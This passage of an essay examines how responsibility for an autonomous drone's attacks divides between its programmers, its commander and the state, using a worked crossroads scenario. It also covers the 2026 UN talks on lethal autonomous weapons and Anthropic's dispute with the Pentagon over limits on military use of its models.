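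Programmers can close part of that gap by making the drone break off when it detects more than five people near its target. To do this, they need to foresee crowds in general, but not this particular one. If the detector recognises 95 per cent of crowds, expected deaths at one o'clock fall from 20 to 1. This is the best case for control in advance, because a human decision about crowds governs the attack.

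The rule works only for circumstances that somebody described beforehand. The refugees may be inside closed lorries, where the detector can't pick them up. Or the troop carrier may have started firing at them, and the drone would still follow the rule and leave, even though destroying the carrier would save most of their lives. A person watching the video could respond in either case, but a commander 40 kilometres away with no video could not, and would have less information about the crossroads than the drone's camera had recorded. The critics are right that somebody must be able to learn of a change and act on it, but having a commander in the chain of command doesn't guarantee that.

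### The freedom not to fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, even assuming that such weapons may be more precise than those under human control and follow the law better. Their reason is that the law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but doesn't oblige them to, so a person can hold fire out of mercy. An autonomous weapon, they argue, would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows.

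If the crowd has passed and the troop carrier is parked at the empty crossroads, with its crew sitting on the roof sharing a cigarette, the crew are lawful targets. A soldier watching them might still decide to let them go. Programmers could add a rule against attacking parked vehicles, but it would apply to every parked vehicle, and nobody would have decided whether to spare these men. Shany and Shereshevsky treat that decision as part of human dignity. They find some support for a legal duty of human control in the general principles of humanitarian law, and more in human rights law.

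This objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, so programmers' foresight can't answer it. The objection seems strongest when an autonomous weapon replaces a soldier who would have seen the crew. It is weaker when the weapon replaces a long-range missile, because those who launch missiles rarely see the people they kill. At noon, the commander was also free not to launch the drone.

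### What the programmers owe the commander

For the two kinds of control to join, the commander needs what the programmers know in a form that is usable on the day. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, include effective warnings, remote deactivation and limits on flight time among the measures that reduce a weapon's risk. They also list insufficient training and over-reliance among the weaknesses that expose soldiers to harm from it. For the drone at the crossroads, the programmers would have to hand over at least this:

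| What the programmers provide | Example | How the commander can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | The crowd detector misses people in closed lorries | Ask the scouts to report lorries as well as people on foot |
| Tested conditions | Daylight, dry roads, no more than 50 people in view | Stop relying on the detector when a larger crowd forms |
| Error rates | The detector recognised 190 of 200 crowds | Estimate the harm if refugees arrive |
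| Warnings | The display flashes when the scene is outside the tested conditions | Look at the video |
| A way to stop the weapon | A radio command ends a dive up to three seconds before impact | Assign someone to watch, with authority to use it |

The last item is of little use without the others, because a person has to know that something is wrong before pressing the button. The stop command also has to arrive quickly. Suppose that the crowd detector has no effect and that armoured vehicles reach the crossroads at random, one every twenty minutes on average. If the scouts' report takes five minutes to become a stop command, the chance that the drone attacks among the refugees before the command arrives is 1 − e^(−5/20), or about 22 per cent. With a fifteen-minute delay, the chance rises to about 53 per cent.

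Jamming raises the chance of an attack, to 95 per cent if the drone has no link and an hour of flight left. If the enemy jams the link on three flights in ten, the overall chance with a five-minute delay is 0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 95%, or about 44 per cent. The commander controls the length of the delay, but the programmers control what the drone does when no command can get through. If they make it fly home whenever it loses the link, the overall chance falls to about 15 per cent, provided it does so before the crowd arrives.

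The army also has to tell the programmers where it plans to use the drone. If the plans include roads that refugees take, the programmers can test it on larger crowds and on lorries.

### When a warning is missing or ignored

Suppose the programmers know that the detector misses people in closed lorries but leave this out of the manual, and the drone kills 12 refugees inside one. As in the bus case, most of the responsibility belongs to the programmers and whoever approved the manual.

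If the manual warned of a fault and the commander ignored the warning, most of the responsibility moves to the commander, but some may stay with the programmers. A warning is reasonable when the fault would take a year to repair, but it is a poor substitute for a repair that an engineer could make in an afternoon, because it leaves a tired officer to compensate for the skipped work.

The company may also have sent the warning to a ministry that never passed it on to the commander, much as the reports of false missile tracks from Jordan never reached the Patriot units in Kuwait. In that case neither the programmers nor the commander failed, and the state should be held responsible because only it could have set up a way to pass the warning on. The state is also responsible if it never trained the commander to use the drone.

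Frequent false alarms can make a warning useless. If a display flashes 40 times a day and only one flash matters, operators will soon stop looking at it. Programmers can foresee this from their system's false-alarm rate, so they shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by pointing to a warning they had reason to think everyone would ignore.

Responsibility can also shift during the flight. The commander may have done everything right at noon, but if the scouts report refugees at half past twelve and the commander leaves the drone in the air, the earlier planning does not excuse what happens at one o'clock.

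### A ban, a standard and a threshold

The ICRC has called since 2021 for an express ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The proposal, which Blanchard and colleagues quote, covers weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable way, which sensibly divides the duty between programmers and commanders. Programmers could break the rule by building an unpredictable weapon, and a commander could break it by using a predictable weapon in a place where its effects can't be predicted.

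Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban needs a cut-off, and there is no natural one. They add that unpredictability may be acceptable if little harm can follow from it. Both points are fair, but the first also applies to many workable laws. For example, legislators set an alcohol limit for drivers even though nobody can say exactly when drink makes a driver unfit.

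The American standard is looser. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. This suits a ship's gun that has seconds to hit a missile. In the crossroads case, an official could say that the commander's judgement at noon was enough, a critic could disagree, and no line in the directive would settle it. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reported in late September that the Pentagon had not yet released the update to the directive that the President ordered in June.

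Blanchard and colleagues propose thresholds of risk, using a framework that climate scientists developed for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They break risk down into four parts:

- Hazard is the source of possible harm, such as a recogniser that makes mistakes or a large warhead.
- Exposure is who and what the weapon can reach.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes those people or things easier to harm.
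- Response is whatever reduces the risk, from a remote stop to an outside audit.

Assessors combine these into an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, and note how good the evidence is. They compare the estimate with the community's risk appetite, the amount of risk it will accept for the benefits. The result determines whether a weapon is prohibited, allowed under conditions or broadly accepted.

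At the crossroads, the hazard is the same at noon and at one o'clock, but exposure rises from nobody to several hundred people. Vulnerability rises too, because refugees on a blocked road can't run. Suppose a government tolerates an expected harm of up to half a death per attack on a troop carrier and prohibits anything above five. The drone would be tolerable at noon, with 0.4 expected deaths, and prohibited an hour later, with 20. A threshold therefore has to apply to each use of the weapon, and somebody has to check it again as conditions change. An estimated 2 per cent chance of a crowd also deserves more trust if it comes from a month of traffic counts than if a planner guessed it.

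Deciding whose appetite for risk should set the threshold is harder. The army gains from the attack, while the refugees bear the risk and may live in a country that has no say in the army's rules. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum with many kinds of participants to decide, but admit that defining a global community for this purpose is difficult. The four parts of their proposal would make a good checklist for a defence ministry now, but a treaty based on them would require states to agree on acceptable deaths, and no group of states is close to doing so.

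### The text from Geneva

The UN's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible international instrument on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair summarised them at a meeting the following week, which is recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements affirm that humanitarian law applies, require control and human judgement, and list measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life. Those measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, and programmers would have to provide much of that understanding.

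American and Russian diplomats removed other wording about foresight when they rewrote the text in the last 15 hours of the talks, according to a Washington Post story that Yu summarises. They cut a requirement to operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way, along with provisions on ethics and on human review before an attack on targets selected by AI. The story relies on three anonymous sources and on documents that the newspaper reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Austria's delegate supports part of this account in the United Nations transcript, complaining that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The delegate did not name them.

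The Post also reported that the deleted clauses resembled provisions of the Pentagon's own 2023 policy. If that is right, the United States opposed an international commitment close to what its own policy already required. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the newspaper that this fits Washington's habit of preferring voluntary guidelines where it wants to keep a military lead. A government can quickly rewrite its own policy, as the United States is now doing, but it can't do that with a treaty.

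The phrase about control is a compromise that states interpret differently. A December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spoke of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Negotiators later settled on "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgement. United Nations transcripts show that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. They also show that Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. On Turkey's reading, a commander's earlier decision could be enough. Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control.

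The definition of an autonomous weapon also affects who counts as its programmer. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon, while the adopted text covers weapons and technology "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a vehicle, a program elsewhere may confirm it as a target and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks that equipment might then count as part of an autonomous weapon, and perhaps need a legal review, merely because it can feed data into one. The people who wrote the software for a traffic camera could become programmers of a weapon without knowing it, and would have had no reason to look for the risks.

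The ICRC (2026) viewed the July draft's definition more favourably. In a working paper for the August session, it called the definition workable and asked states not to weaken it or narrow its scope. Both views have merit, since a broad definition makes it harder for a state to escape the rules by splitting a weapon into parts, but also harder for the makers of those parts to know that the rules apply to them.

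### What states agreed on 21 November 2026

The expert group's report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had argued in September that the report understated the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. On 21 November, after five days of talks, the parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, as the conference president, Julien Thöni, put it in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They settled on "elaborate" because some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

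The same expert group will do the work in 2027 and 2028. The legal news site Jurist reports that the states will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They also left open which weapons the instrument will prohibit and which it will only regulate. Thöni expects that question to be settled over the next two years.

The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a few objecting states can block an agreement. The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

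For now, the agreement imposes no duties on programmers or commanders, who are still bound by existing law and national policies.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no international rule in place, the AI developer Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

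Anthropic set the limit on weapons mainly because of concerns about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them. He added that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. Pentagon officials said they wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and that a company should not dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

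The courts have so far split. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

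The appeals ruling poses a problem for any theory that assigns control to programmers, because the majority treated their power to influence how software behaves as a danger to the buyer. Programmers can control a risk only if they have the power to reduce it, and for software that is largely the same power.

Every supplier that can update a weapon has some influence over its use, including Helsing, whose updates Ukrainian crews depend on. A drone's maker could, for example, send an update that stopped it from firing. Most people would be grateful if the maker did this to protect refugees it had seen. But if the maker had simply turned against the war, the commander would lose control of a weapon in the middle of a battle, and nobody could know beforehand which would happen. An army could remove most of the danger by holding a frozen copy of the software and approving each update before installing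 it. The developer would still control the design, the tests and the warnings, though repairs would take longer to reach the front.

Custody of the software would not settle who decides whether it is reliable enough. The developer usually knows more about the model, while the government knows where it will use the weapon and has to answer to voters and other states for the results. A statement that frontier models are not reliable enough is also very general foresight, closer to "complex software has bugs" than to a failure rate such as "10 of 200 buses". Failure rates for particular tasks would give the Pentagon something specific to accept, dispute or plan around.

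The limit Anthropic wanted would also have left much of the military's use of its models unaffected, because software that only proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon. According to the Washington Post story that Yu summarises, the US military used the company's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A single team checking them one by one would have had about as little time for each as the Patriot crew, which had a minute before it fired on the Tornado.

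Once a government has the evidence about a model's failures, it has a stronger claim than the developer to decide which lawful risks its own forces take. The developer is still not obliged to sell it the model for every purpose. Refusing to sell is one of the few powers a developer keeps after training, and the only one that works when the buyer has read the warning and disagrees. A developer that expects to be penalized for refusing is less able to act on what it foresees, and it would be unfair to hold its programmers responsible for the risk as if they had been free to refuse.
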